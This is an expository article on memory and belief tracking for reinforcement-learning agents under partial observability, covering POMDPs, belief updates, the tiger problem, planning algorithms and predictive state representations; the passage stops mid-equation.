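# Memory and generalisation in agents that act on partial observations

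## What changes when an agent cannot see the full state

Partial observability means that an agent has to act without seeing everything that matters for the outcome. A robot in an office building gets readings only from the hallway where it stands, and many hallways look alike. A program that defends a computer network gets alerts but cannot see the intruder directly. In both cases, earlier observations may contain information that the latest one lacks, so the agent does better if it keeps a record of its past. Control theorists and operations researchers worked out the mathematics from the 1960s on. Most current work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial, error and reward.

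### When nothing is hidden

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which the agent sees the state of its environment at every step, and the state contains all that matters for the future. It has five parts, $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$, the states the environment can be in, and $A$, the actions open to the agent;
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
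- $R(s, a)$, the reward to expect at once from taking $a$ in $s$;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, nothing earlier makes any difference to what happens next. A photograph of a chessboard is not quite Markov because the right to castle depends on whether the king has moved, which the photograph doesn't show.

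The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode (one run from start to finish):

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) interpret the discounted sum of rewards as the total reward to expect if the run ends at each step with probability $1 - \gamma$. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.98$, the run lasts fifty steps on average.

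A policy maps the information an agent has, such as the current state, to an action or to probabilities over actions. In an MDP, some fixed rule from states to single actions does as well as any policy that uses the whole history or randomises its actions. Once the state is hidden, a fixed rule from the current observation to a single action can do worse than a policy that uses the history, and worse than one that randomises.

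### Learning a policy from reward

If $T$ and $R$ are known, the best policy can be computed from them. Reinforcement learning is for the case where they are unknown and the agent has only samples, each consisting of a state, the action it took there, the reward it received and the next state.

Many methods go through a value function. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The best achievable $Q$ satisfies an equation that ties each state to its successors:

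$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning turns this equation into an update. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ a little towards the reward it just received plus $\gamma$ times its highest estimate at the next state. Once the estimates settle, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly, along an estimate of the direction in which the return rises:

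$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat{A}\right]$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Estimating the advantage usually requires a value function, so many algorithms learn a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together.

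Methods also differ in whose experience they can learn from. An on-policy method learns from data that the current policy has just gathered, then throws it away after the update. An off-policy method such as Q-learning can use data from older policies or from another agent.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic method. PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates the advantages, and then makes several passes of gradient steps over the same batch of data. These repeated steps could carry the policy too far, so PPO clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to move further.

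### Hiding the state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. It adds two elements to the MDP tuple, giving $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O, \gamma)$. $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and the observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. A full specification also includes the probabilities of the starting states. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lambrechts, 2025) lets the observation depend on the state alone, which loses no generality because the state can be defined to include the last action.

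The environment still obeys the Markov condition. The observations do not: two agents that see the same thing now, and do the same thing next, may have different futures in store because their pasts differ. The raw material for a decision is therefore the history, the sequence of all observations and actions so far in the episode:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy in a POMDP may use any part of this. A memoryless policy uses only $o_t$.

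When the state is hidden, actions also serve to gather information. A robot that stops to ask the way loses time but learns where it is. If it walks on, it may crash and learn that it was in a dead end. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since nearly every action does some of both. An optimal policy weighs both effects by how much they contribute to expected return.

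### The T-maze

The T-maze in Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) is a small example of a task that requires memory. The agent starts at one end of a corridor. At the other end is a junction, and the goal lies to the north or south of it, with equal probability in each episode. A "road sign" at the starting cell shows which. The agent can move north, east, south or west. It receives a reward of 4 for the correct turn at the junction and −0.1 for the wrong one, and either turn ends the episode. Standing still also gives a reward of −0.1.

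Each observation is three binary digits. In a maze where the junction lies ten moves from the start there are 11 cells and two possible goal sides, so 22 states. The agent can tell apart only four kinds:

| Observation | Place | States behind it | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | start, first sign | 1 | east |
| 110 | start, second sign | 1 | east |
| 101 | corridor | 18 | east |
| 010 | junction | 2 | north in one, south in the other |

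If a memoryless policy turns north with probability $p$ on seeing 010, it succeeds with probability $p$ when the goal is north and $1-p$ when the goal is south. Its average success rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for every $p$, so the expected reward at the junction is 1.95 instead of 4. A memoryless policy could react to the sign by staying at the start in half the episodes and then turn correctly whenever it reaches the junction, but it would still reach the goal in at most half of all episodes. More training does not help, because the policy's input at the junction does not show where the goal is.

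If the agent has one bit of storage, it records which sign it saw at the start, leaves the bit unchanged in the corridor, and uses it to turn the correct way at the junction every time.

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different states look the same to an agent. The term comes from Whitehead and Ballard's *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991), in which an agent moved blocks but registered only the few it was attending to. The aliasing therefore came from selective attention rather than a bad sensor. The agent had to attend to the right blocks to learn the task, but it couldn't tell which blocks those were until it knew the task.

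Aliasing is harmless when the best action is the same in all the aliased states. The 18 corridor states are indistinguishable, but the best action in each is to walk east, so only the aliasing of the two junction states matters. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, a 2025 benchmark paper, includes a ten-step T-maze and, for comparison, a "fully observable" version. The observation in that version has four binary entries, of which two always show the hallway the agent is in and one marks the junction. These entries can't distinguish the ten corridor cells, but they are enough for an agent to act optimally.

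How much an agent must remember therefore depends on its later decisions. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this exact for an agent that must imitate a given expert. In one of their tasks, a robot sees two binary cues, one for how to grasp an object and one for where to place it, and then waits. Its action while waiting doesn't depend on the cues, but it must still remember both, which takes two bits. After the grasp it needs one bit, and after the placement none. If the placement cue will reappear before the robot has to place the object, the robot need not remember it. By the same reasoning, an agent in the T-maze must remember one bit for as long as it is in the corridor, however long the corridor is.

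An agent with enough memory for a task may still not learn to use it well. Bakker also tested a table-based learner with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off, which in principle is all the maze requires. It did worst of the three learners he compared. He thinks this is probably because the learner computes no gradient linking past events to later reward, so it gets little guidance on when to set the bit.

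### What a memoryless learner can lose

In the T-maze the loss is limited to half the episodes. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses a smaller example to show that the loss can be arbitrarily large. The example has two states, which look identical, and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The actions swap roles between the states.

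With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that sees the state collects 1 at every step, for a return of 10. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action gets at best 1 once and then $-1$ at every later step, for a return of $-8$. One that tosses a fair coin at every step has an expected return of 0. Randomness helps here, although an MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. Increasing $R$ can make all of these gaps arbitrarily large.

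An agent that alternates its two actions gets at worst one $-1$ and then 1 forever, a return of 8. To alternate, it has to remember its last action. The observation never changes in this problem, so a record of observations alone would show only how much time had passed. This is a good reason to include actions in the definition of a history.

Hidden state also causes problems for learning algorithms. In an MDP, Q-learning learns the right values from data produced by any behaviour, provided that every action keeps occurring in every state. In a POMDP, the value of an observation is an average over the hidden states that can produce it, weighted by how often each occurs, and Singh and colleagues point out that those frequencies depend on the behaviour. Suppose the T-maze data come from an agent that usually walks down the corridor after sign 011 and usually dawdles after 110. When this agent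 reaches the junction, the goal is nearly always on the same side, so a memoryless Q-learner assigns a value of almost 4 to turning that way. Under a policy that always walks to the junction, the same turn is worth 1.95.

Even finding the best memoryless policy is hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The same paper adds that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable domains. A good benchmark score is therefore evidence that an agent uses memory only if a memoryless policy would have scored worse.

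### The whole history is enough, and too much

The full history is always a sufficient input for a policy. At time $t$ it contains everything the agent has received and done, so any behaviour, whatever memory the agent uses, is a (possibly random) rule from histories to actions. No agent can do better than the best such rule. The history and the next action determine the probabilities of the next reward and observation, and the new history is the old one with that action and observation added at the end. Histories therefore meet the Markov condition. Lambrechts calls the result the history MDP, and everything from the fully observable case, including values, Q-learning, actors and critics, applies to it with $h$ in place of $s$.

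"Enough" here means enough for the best this agent can do, which may be far worse than what an agent that sees the full state can do. If the T-maze had no road sign, even a perfect record of the episode would not help the agent choose which way to turn at the junction.

The difficulty is that with $A$ actions and $O$ observations, the number of possible histories after $t$ steps grows as $(A \times O)^t$. The T-maze has four actions and four observations, so ten steps give $16^{10}$, or about 1.1 trillion sequences. Most of them cannot happen, because the maze is deterministic after the sign, but the sign and the ten moves alone still allow about two million. The decision at the junction depends on which of two groups the history belongs to.

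A learner that treats every history as a separate state will rarely see the same long history twice, and what it learns from one does not carry over to the next. Early training makes this worse. Bakker describes how his agent at first wanders and takes many steps to reach the junction, so its histories vary widely from one episode to the next. The histories become short and regular enough for the sign to stand out only after the agent has learned to walk straight to the junction.

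In practice, working systems compress the history into a summary of manageable size, and the policy acts on that summary. Lambrechts calls it rather crude to treat the history as a state and let a recurrent neural network compress it, but grants that this has proved quite effective. The ideal summary is a sufficient statistic, which keeps everything needed to act optimally. The classical example is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. In the T-maze, a single bit and the current observation are enough.

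Building such an agent raises two questions. The first is how the agent can compress its history into something small enough to store and learn from while keeping what its later decisions need. The second is whether it will still work in environments it did not meet in training. An agent trained only in ten-step mazes might have learned to turn when it sees the junction, or to turn after ten moves. Both strategies earn the same reward in training, but only the first works in a longer corridor. The two questions are related, because an agent in an unfamiliar environment also lacks a fact it needs, namely which environment it is in. Lambrechts observes that learning to generalise over a family of POMDPs can itself be framed as a POMDP.

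## Tracking a probability over hidden states

An agent that knows the transition probabilities $T$ and the observation probabilities $O$ can track its belief state exactly, as one probability for each hidden state, and discard the history. The idea goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

### Predict, then correct

Suppose the agent holds the belief $b$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. The prediction step pushes every probability through the transition model, as if the agent had acted with its eyes shut:

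$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

The correction step is Bayes' rule. It multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of seeing $o$ in that state, then rescales so that everything sums to 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}, \qquad \Pr(o \mid a,b) = \sum_{s'} O(o \mid s',a)\,\bar b(s')$$

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal and looks different, while the other three look the same. The agent is equally likely to start in cells 1, 2 and 4. A step east works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. After one step east, the predicted probabilities for the four cells are (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300). The agent does not see the goal, so the probability of cell 3 becomes zero, and rescaling gives (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second step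 east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent can now be fairly sure that it is at the east end, even though every cell it has seen looked the same.

The update needs only the old belief, the action and the observation. The belief also determines the expected reward for $a$, which is the average of $R(s,a)$ under $b$, and the probability of each next observation, which is the denominator above. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same expected future rewards and observation probabilities under any plan, so the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history.

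A POMDP is also an MDP whose states are beliefs. Its reward is the expected reward under the current belief, $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$. Taking action $a$ in belief $b$ leads to the belief updated on observation $o$ with probability $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$. An optimal policy for this belief MDP is optimal for the POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the reward looks strange, since the agent seems to earn it merely for believing that it is in a good state. The definition works because, under a correct model, $b(s)$ is the true probability of being in $s$. An agent with a wrong model of its sensors can expect rewards that it does not receive.

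The difficulty is that beliefs are continuous. With two hidden states, the possible beliefs form a line segment, and with three they form a triangle. The T-maze has 22 states, so its space of possible beliefs has 21 dimensions.

### The tiger problem

The standard small example comes from the same paper. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

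Listening does not move the tiger, so only the correction step changes the belief. From a belief of 0.5, one report of "left" gives $0.85 \times 0.5 / (0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5) = 0.85$. A second report of "left" raises it to $0.85^2 / (0.85^2 + 0.15^2) = 0.97$. Opposite reports cancel, so the belief depends only on how many more reports favour one side than the other. If the agent is right about the tiger's side with probability $p$, opening the other door has an expected reward of $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$.

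| Lead in reports | Belief in the likelier side | Expected reward for opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

An agent that acted only on the most probable state would open a door after one report, for an average reward of −6.5. Listening again is better, although it gives a reward of −1.

Kaelbling and colleagues find that the optimal policy over a long run is to listen until one side has a lead of two. This takes 2.7 listens on average and finds the safe door 97% of the time, for a net gain of about 4 per door. Waiting for a lead of three would be safer, but it takes 4.2 listens, and the average reward per step falls from 1.08 to 0.98 because the extra listening delays the next pair of doors.

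The agent can run this policy with a counter that goes from −2 to 2, without tracking probabilities. The counter's range depends on the sensor's accuracy, and if listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five. In general, nobody knows a bound, in terms of the size of the problem, on how much memory an optimal policy needs, and in some problems no finite amount is enough.

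### Why the value function is piecewise linear and convex

Suppose $t$ steps remain, and fix a complete plan for them: a first action, then a next action for each possible observation, and so on. This is a policy tree. In each hidden state $s$, tree $p$ has some expected return $\alpha_p(s)$. The agent does not know the state, so the tree is worth the average of these numbers under the belief, which is a linear function of $b$. The best the agent can do is to pick the best tree for its belief:

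$$V_t(b) = \max_p \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s)$$

A maximum over finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex, as Smallwood and Sondik showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973).

Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one step to go there are three trees, whose expected returns are the lines $10 - 110b$ for opening the left door, $110b - 100$ for opening the right door and $-1$ for listening. Opening the left door is best when $b$ is below 0.1, opening the right door is best when it is above 0.9, and listening is best in between. With two steps to go there are 27 trees, because each of the three first actions can be followed by any of three actions after each of the two reports. Only five of these trees are best for some value of $b$. All five start with listening, because opening a door resets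 the tiger's position and leaves the agent with one step and no information. One of the five is to listen, then open the left door if the report was "right" and listen again otherwise. Its expected return is −16.85 if the tiger is on the left and 7.35 if it is on the right, and it is the best tree for $b$ between 0.02 and 0.39.

Information has value because the value function is convex in the belief. An observation leaves the belief unchanged on average. For example, a report moves a belief of 0.5 to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. The average of the value function at those two points is at least its value at 0.5, so an observation that carries no penalty never lowers the expected value. An observation that carries a penalty is worth making if the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

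Exact solvers work backwards from the last step. If $|V|$ trees are useful with $t-1$ steps to go, there are $|A| \cdot |V|^{|\Omega|}$ candidates with $t$ steps to go. Without pruning, the tiger problem has 27 trees at two steps, 2,187 at three and about 14 million at four. Kaelbling and colleagues' witness algorithm avoids listing all the candidates, but in 1998 it was impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations. With an infinite horizon, the value function remains convex but can have infinitely many pieces, although a long enough finite horizon approximates it to any desired accuracy.

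Point-based solvers optimise only for a sample of beliefs that the agent could reach, usually found by simulation, and keep one vector $\alpha$ for each. To update a point, the solver computes the belief that would follow each action and observation, finds the best existing vector for each of those beliefs, and combines these into one new vector. The number of vectors therefore stays fixed instead of growing rapidly. Each vector assigns a value to every belief, so updating one point also benefits nearby beliefs. This works well when the reachable beliefs are few or close together. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts at 0.5 and opens a door once one side leads by two observations can hold only five beliefs.

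### QMDP and Monte Carlo tree search

QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling proposed in 1995, is a much cheaper shortcut. The planner solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$, and then picks the action with the highest average under the belief:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. An agent then has no reason to act just to gather information, since it will get that information anyway.

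This flaw doesn't show in the tiger problem. For an agent that could see the tiger, the future is worth the same after any action, so QMDP compares only immediate rewards, which are −1 for listening and $110p - 100$ for opening. It listens until $p$ exceeds 0.9, which takes a lead of two. This is optimal, but only because no other action lets the agent wait with a smaller penalty. If there were a fourth action, standing still, with a reward of 0 and no information, QMDP would value it 1 point above listening at every belief, and 45 points above opening a door when the belief is 0.5. The agent would stand still forever and earn nothing, although listening before opening would earn it about 4 per door.

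Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, doesn't have this flaw. It also needs no tables of $T$ and $O$, only a simulator that the agent can run. The agent represents its belief as a bag of sampled states, or particles. Before each real action it runs many simulations, each from a state drawn from the bag. A simulation moves through a search tree whose nodes are histories, and at history $h$ it takes the action with the highest

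$$\hat Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the average return of earlier simulations that took $a$ at $h$, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions. Past the edge of the tree, the simulation follows a simple default policy to the end, and its return updates the averages along its path. After the real action and observation, the agent moves to the matching branch of the tree, and the simulated states that reached that branch become its new bag.

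The choice at a node depends on the history, not the simulated state. In the search, listening therefore gains its value from the right source, the agent's ability to act differently after different reports. Silver and Veness used POMCP on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states.

The main weakness is the belief update, which uses rejection sampling to keep only the simulated states whose simulated observations match the real one. Jiang (2025) points out in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* that the computation needed to do this exactly grows exponentially with the length of the history, even when there are few possible observations. Practical versions rely on problem-specific heuristics to maintain enough simulated states.

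### How hard the general problem is

A computer can find an optimal policy in polynomial time when the state is visible. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden and the horizon is finite. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably harder than the NP-complete problems. They also showed that an optimal policy most likely has no efficient implementation at run time, even after unlimited precomputation.

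Restricting the agent to small policies makes finding the best policy somewhat easier. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, the problem is then NP^PP-complete, and NP^PP lies between NP and PSPACE. Even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is hard, since that problem is PP-complete and PP contains NP.

Over an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given value. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves this for total reward with and without discounting. With discounting, distant rewards count for almost nothing, so a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by solving a long enough finite problem, but it cannot always determine whether the optimum exceeds an exact threshold. All of these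 results are about the worst case, and some POMDPs, such as the tiger problem, can be solved with a page of arithmetic.

### Feeding a set of particles to a policy

A robot's position is continuous, and a network defender has no table of the intruder's transition probabilities. For continuous or complicated states, the usual tool is a particle filter, which stores the belief as $N$ possible states $x_i$, called particles, with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. At each step, the filter moves every particle by sampling from the transition model, multiplies its weight by the likelihood of the new observation, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the filter draws a new set from the current particles in proportion to their weights. The filter still needs a model, but only one that can sample next states and compute the likelihood of observations.

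The policy is usually a neural network that expects a vector of fixed length. A set of particles has no natural order, so listing them makes the input depend on an arbitrary ordering. Reducing them to a mean and covariance takes little compute, and BetaZero, a tree-search planner from 2024, does something similar with a mean and standard deviation. But a belief with one broad peak can then have the same summary as a belief with two separate peaks, and the two may require very different actions.

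Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, compared nine encodings with everything else held fixed, including the filter, the policy network and the learning algorithm (PPO). They trained five seeds per condition for 1 to 6 million steps and tested each on 300 episodes. The encodings fall into three families:

- summary statistics, which are either the mean and covariance ("Gaussian") or moments up to the eighth;
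- features from the cumulant-generating function, $K(t) = \log \sum_i w_i e^{t^\top x_i}$, at 64 probe points $t$, or from its gradient, which is the particles' mean after a reweighting towards the direction $t$;
- neural networks for sets. Deep Sets and PointNet process each particle separately, then take a weighted sum or a maximum. The Set Transformer uses attention to compare particles with one another before it pools them.

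A tenth agent received a stack of recent observations instead of a belief.

The eight tasks require different things of the belief. In Car–Flag the agent must visit a region that reveals which end of a track gives the reward. In the three Ant Tag tasks a simulated four-legged robot hunts a target that it can see only at close range. The Lantern version shortens that range. In the Hideout version the target is in one of two pairs of dens. The beliefs for the two pairs have identical means and covariances, and entering a den of the wrong pair ends the episode in failure. In Odd–Even the agent must identify a hidden integer from 1 to 50, and every observation has the same parity as the answer. In the beacon tasks the agent must reach all five radio beacons (Sweep), only the one that transmits least often (Faint), or only the one whose signals scatter most (Diffuse).

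These are the success rates for six of the ten agents when reward alone trained the encoder and policy together. For Beacon Sweep, the number is the share of beacons reached.

| Task | Gaussian | Gradient features (learned probes) | Deep Sets | PointNet | Set Transformer | Frame stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Ant Tag | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
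| Lantern Ant Tag | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Hideout Ant Tag | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Odd–Even | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Beacon Sweep | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Faint Beacon | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Diffuse Beacon | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Encoding the belief as a mean and covariance fails on Hideout Ant Tag, which was designed to make it fail. The better encodings all reach success rates of only about 0.75, close to the 0.74 probability that the target is in the nearer den of the correct pair. Their policies may therefore only be finding the right pair and searching its nearer den. No encoding works on Faint Beacon, where walking to a random beacon would succeed 20% of the time.

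The frame-stack column is a weaker comparison than it looks. On the Ant Tag tasks, the stack held only eight observations, most of them without a sighting. On the beacon tasks, the stack started each episode empty, while the other agents had the finished belief from the first step.

Gupta and colleagues then pretrained the encoders before any reinforcement learning, either to reconstruct the particle set or to predict a label that matters for the task, such as the offset to the correct beacon. On Beacon Sweep, reconstruction raised the Set Transformer's score from 0.21 to 0.87, or to 0.95 if PPO continued to train the encoder. This suggests that the network already had the capacity to solve the task and PPO failed to find the solution. On Faint Beacon, reconstruction left the score at 0.13, but predicting the label raised it to 0.88. On Odd–Even, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.62 with reconstruction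 and to 0.87 with the label.

Pretraining on labels can also hurt performance. On Lantern Ant Tag, where the label was the target's position, it cut Deep Sets from 0.59 to 0.30. The target is out of sight for most of that task, so a single guess at its position discards the uncertainty that the agent needs to search well. An encoding that reproduces the belief faithfully therefore does not guarantee good control, and a task label helps only when it is close to the actual decision. Each pretrained encoder came from a single pretraining run, so the spread across seeds understates the real variation. The labels also contain information that a deployed agent would not have.

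### Learning the belief itself

An agent that has no model to filter with can learn one. In deep variational reinforcement learning (DVRL; Igl et al., 2018), each particle is a vector in a learned latent space instead of a state of a known simulator. One network proposes each particle's next value, and another predicts the observation from it. Particles that predicted the real observation well gain weight, and a recurrent network encodes the whole set as one vector for the policy. Training combines the usual actor-critic loss with a term that raises the probability the model assigns to the observed sequence. This term resembles reconstruction pretraining and may have the same weakness, since the model has to use capacity on whatever helps predict observations, whether or not it matters for a decision.

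*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the classical approach. It learns a latent model of the POMDP and trains a separate network to imitate the Bayes update in that model. The network outputs a full distribution over latent states. The paper's proofs relate the quality of these beliefs to quantities that training minimises. However, the method needs the true state during training.

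### Choosing between approximate beliefs in a simulator

Even with a perfect simulator, it may not be possible to compute the belief. Suppose an engineer wants to restart a simulator from a situation recorded in the real world. The record contains only observations and actions, but the simulator also has internal variables, and the correct way to set them is to sample from the belief. Loading internal variables saved from an earlier simulation doesn't work as a replacement, because a policy trained that way can come to depend on information it won't have later. The engineer may have several approximate samplers, and Jiang asks how to choose the best one when the simulator can generate samples but can't provide probabilities.

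One method chooses among candidate samplers by comparing the hidden states they draw with the true ones. The engineer runs the simulator and records histories along with the true internal state at the end of each. For each pair of candidates and each history, the method draws a batch of states from both candidates and trains a classifier to tell the batches apart. It then applies the classifier to the true state and to a fresh sample from each candidate. The method selects the sampler whose states get classifier scores closest to those of the true states, on average over all histories. The classifier takes only states as input, so the engineer doesn't have to design a network that reads whole histories. The number of histories needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

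The other method compares the next observation that each candidate leads to. It ignores errors in internal variables that never affect anything visible, but it can also miss errors that matter later. For example, a sampler for the T-maze might be exact everywhere except in the fifth cell, where it always puts the goal to the north. The next observation from there is another stretch of corridor wherever the goal is, so the test cannot catch the error. If the simulator is then restarted in the fifth cell after a sign that pointed south, a good policy will eventually turn south, and the simulator will mark it wrong every time.

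Jiang corrects for such a sampler by drawing a new hidden state from it after every simulated step, given the full history so far. In the sixth cell this sampler is correct again, so the run ends properly. However, each draw can introduce new error. If $\epsilon$ is the average error of the chosen sampler and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return, comparing hidden states and resetting once gives a value estimate that is off by at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ on average. Comparing observations and resetting at every step multiplies that bound by the number of steps left.

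Both bounds assume that one of the candidates is exactly right. They also hold only for histories like those in the test data, and a new policy produces different ones. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action along some path, the bound after ten steps grows by a factor of $2^{10}$, about a thousand. The factor can be much smaller if every sampler depends on the history only through a known summary with few values. The new policy can then produce unfamiliar histories, as long as the old policy reached each value of the summary often enough.

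## Summaries of the past defined by what they predict

To keep a belief state, an agent needs a list of hidden states, which someone must write or the agent must learn from data that never includes those states. An agent can instead store predictions of observations, rewards, or the next value of its own summary of the past, all of which it can check later.

### States made of tests

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) describes a system's state by the predicted results of tests, which are sequences of actions and observations. The prediction for test $t$ after history $h$, written $P(t \mid h)$, is the probability of seeing the test's observations in order if the agent takes the test's actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a vector $p(h)$ of predictions for a few core tests, chosen so that they determine the prediction for every other test.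 In a linear PSR, every prediction is a weighted sum of the core predictions, and the weights for each test are the same after every history.

When the agent takes action $a$ and sees $o$, the new prediction for core test $t_i$ follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$p_i(hao) = \frac{P(a\,o\,t_i \mid h)}{P(a\,o \mid h)}$$

The numerator and denominator are both predictions for tests, so the agent can compute them from the old vector.

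The tiger problem, in which listening identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85, needs two core tests. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the agent hears "left" if it listens now, and $p_R$ the probability that it hears "right". To update $p_L$ after a report of "left", the agent needs the probability of hearing "left" twice in a row:

$$P(\text{left, left} \mid h) = 0.8725\,p_L - 0.1275\,p_R$$

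These two weights are the only ones that give $0.85^2$ when the tiger is certainly on the left and $0.15^2$ when it is certainly on the right. One of them is negative, so they cannot be probabilities. The agent starts with $p_L = p_R = 0.5$, so the formula gives 0.3725, and dividing by 0.5 gives a new $p_L$ of 0.745. A second "left" would raise it to 0.829, and a "right" instead would return it to 0.5. A belief state leads to the same numbers, but this agent's record does not refer to the tiger.

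Littman and colleagues prove that a linear PSR never needs more core tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. In the proof, they build the tests one step at a time. For each test they list the probability of success from every hidden state, and they keep the test only if this list is not a weighted sum of the lists for the tests already kept. With $n$ states they can keep at most $n$ tests, so the search stops.

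Their own example has five cells in a row. The action "float" moves the system one cell left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already there, and 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. That probability drops to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it approaches 0.2 in the long run. A fixed number of recent steps isn't enough to work it out, because the last reset can always lie further back. Predictions for two tests are enough in principle. One test is to reset now and see 1, and the other is to float once, then reset and see 1. Updating only those two predictions takes a nonlinear rule, and the linear version needs five tests, as many as there are cells.

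Predictive state representations (PSRs) can be far smaller than belief states when a system consists of independent parts, because the number of tests grows with the sum of the parts' sizes, while the number of joint states grows with their product. In 2002 it was not known whether an agent could learn a PSR from data as easily as it can count recent sequences. Researchers later learned approximate PSRs with spectral methods and with gradient descent.

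Predicting observations can also be the wrong objective. If the agent in the T-maze could not walk back to the road sign, no later observation would depend on which side the goal is on. A PSR could then discard what the sign showed, even though the final reward depends on it.

### Predicting the reward and the next summary

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, build the reward into the definition. They call a summary $z$ of the history an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action:

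$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid h, a] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid z, a], \qquad P(z' \mid h, a) = P(z' \mid z, a)$$

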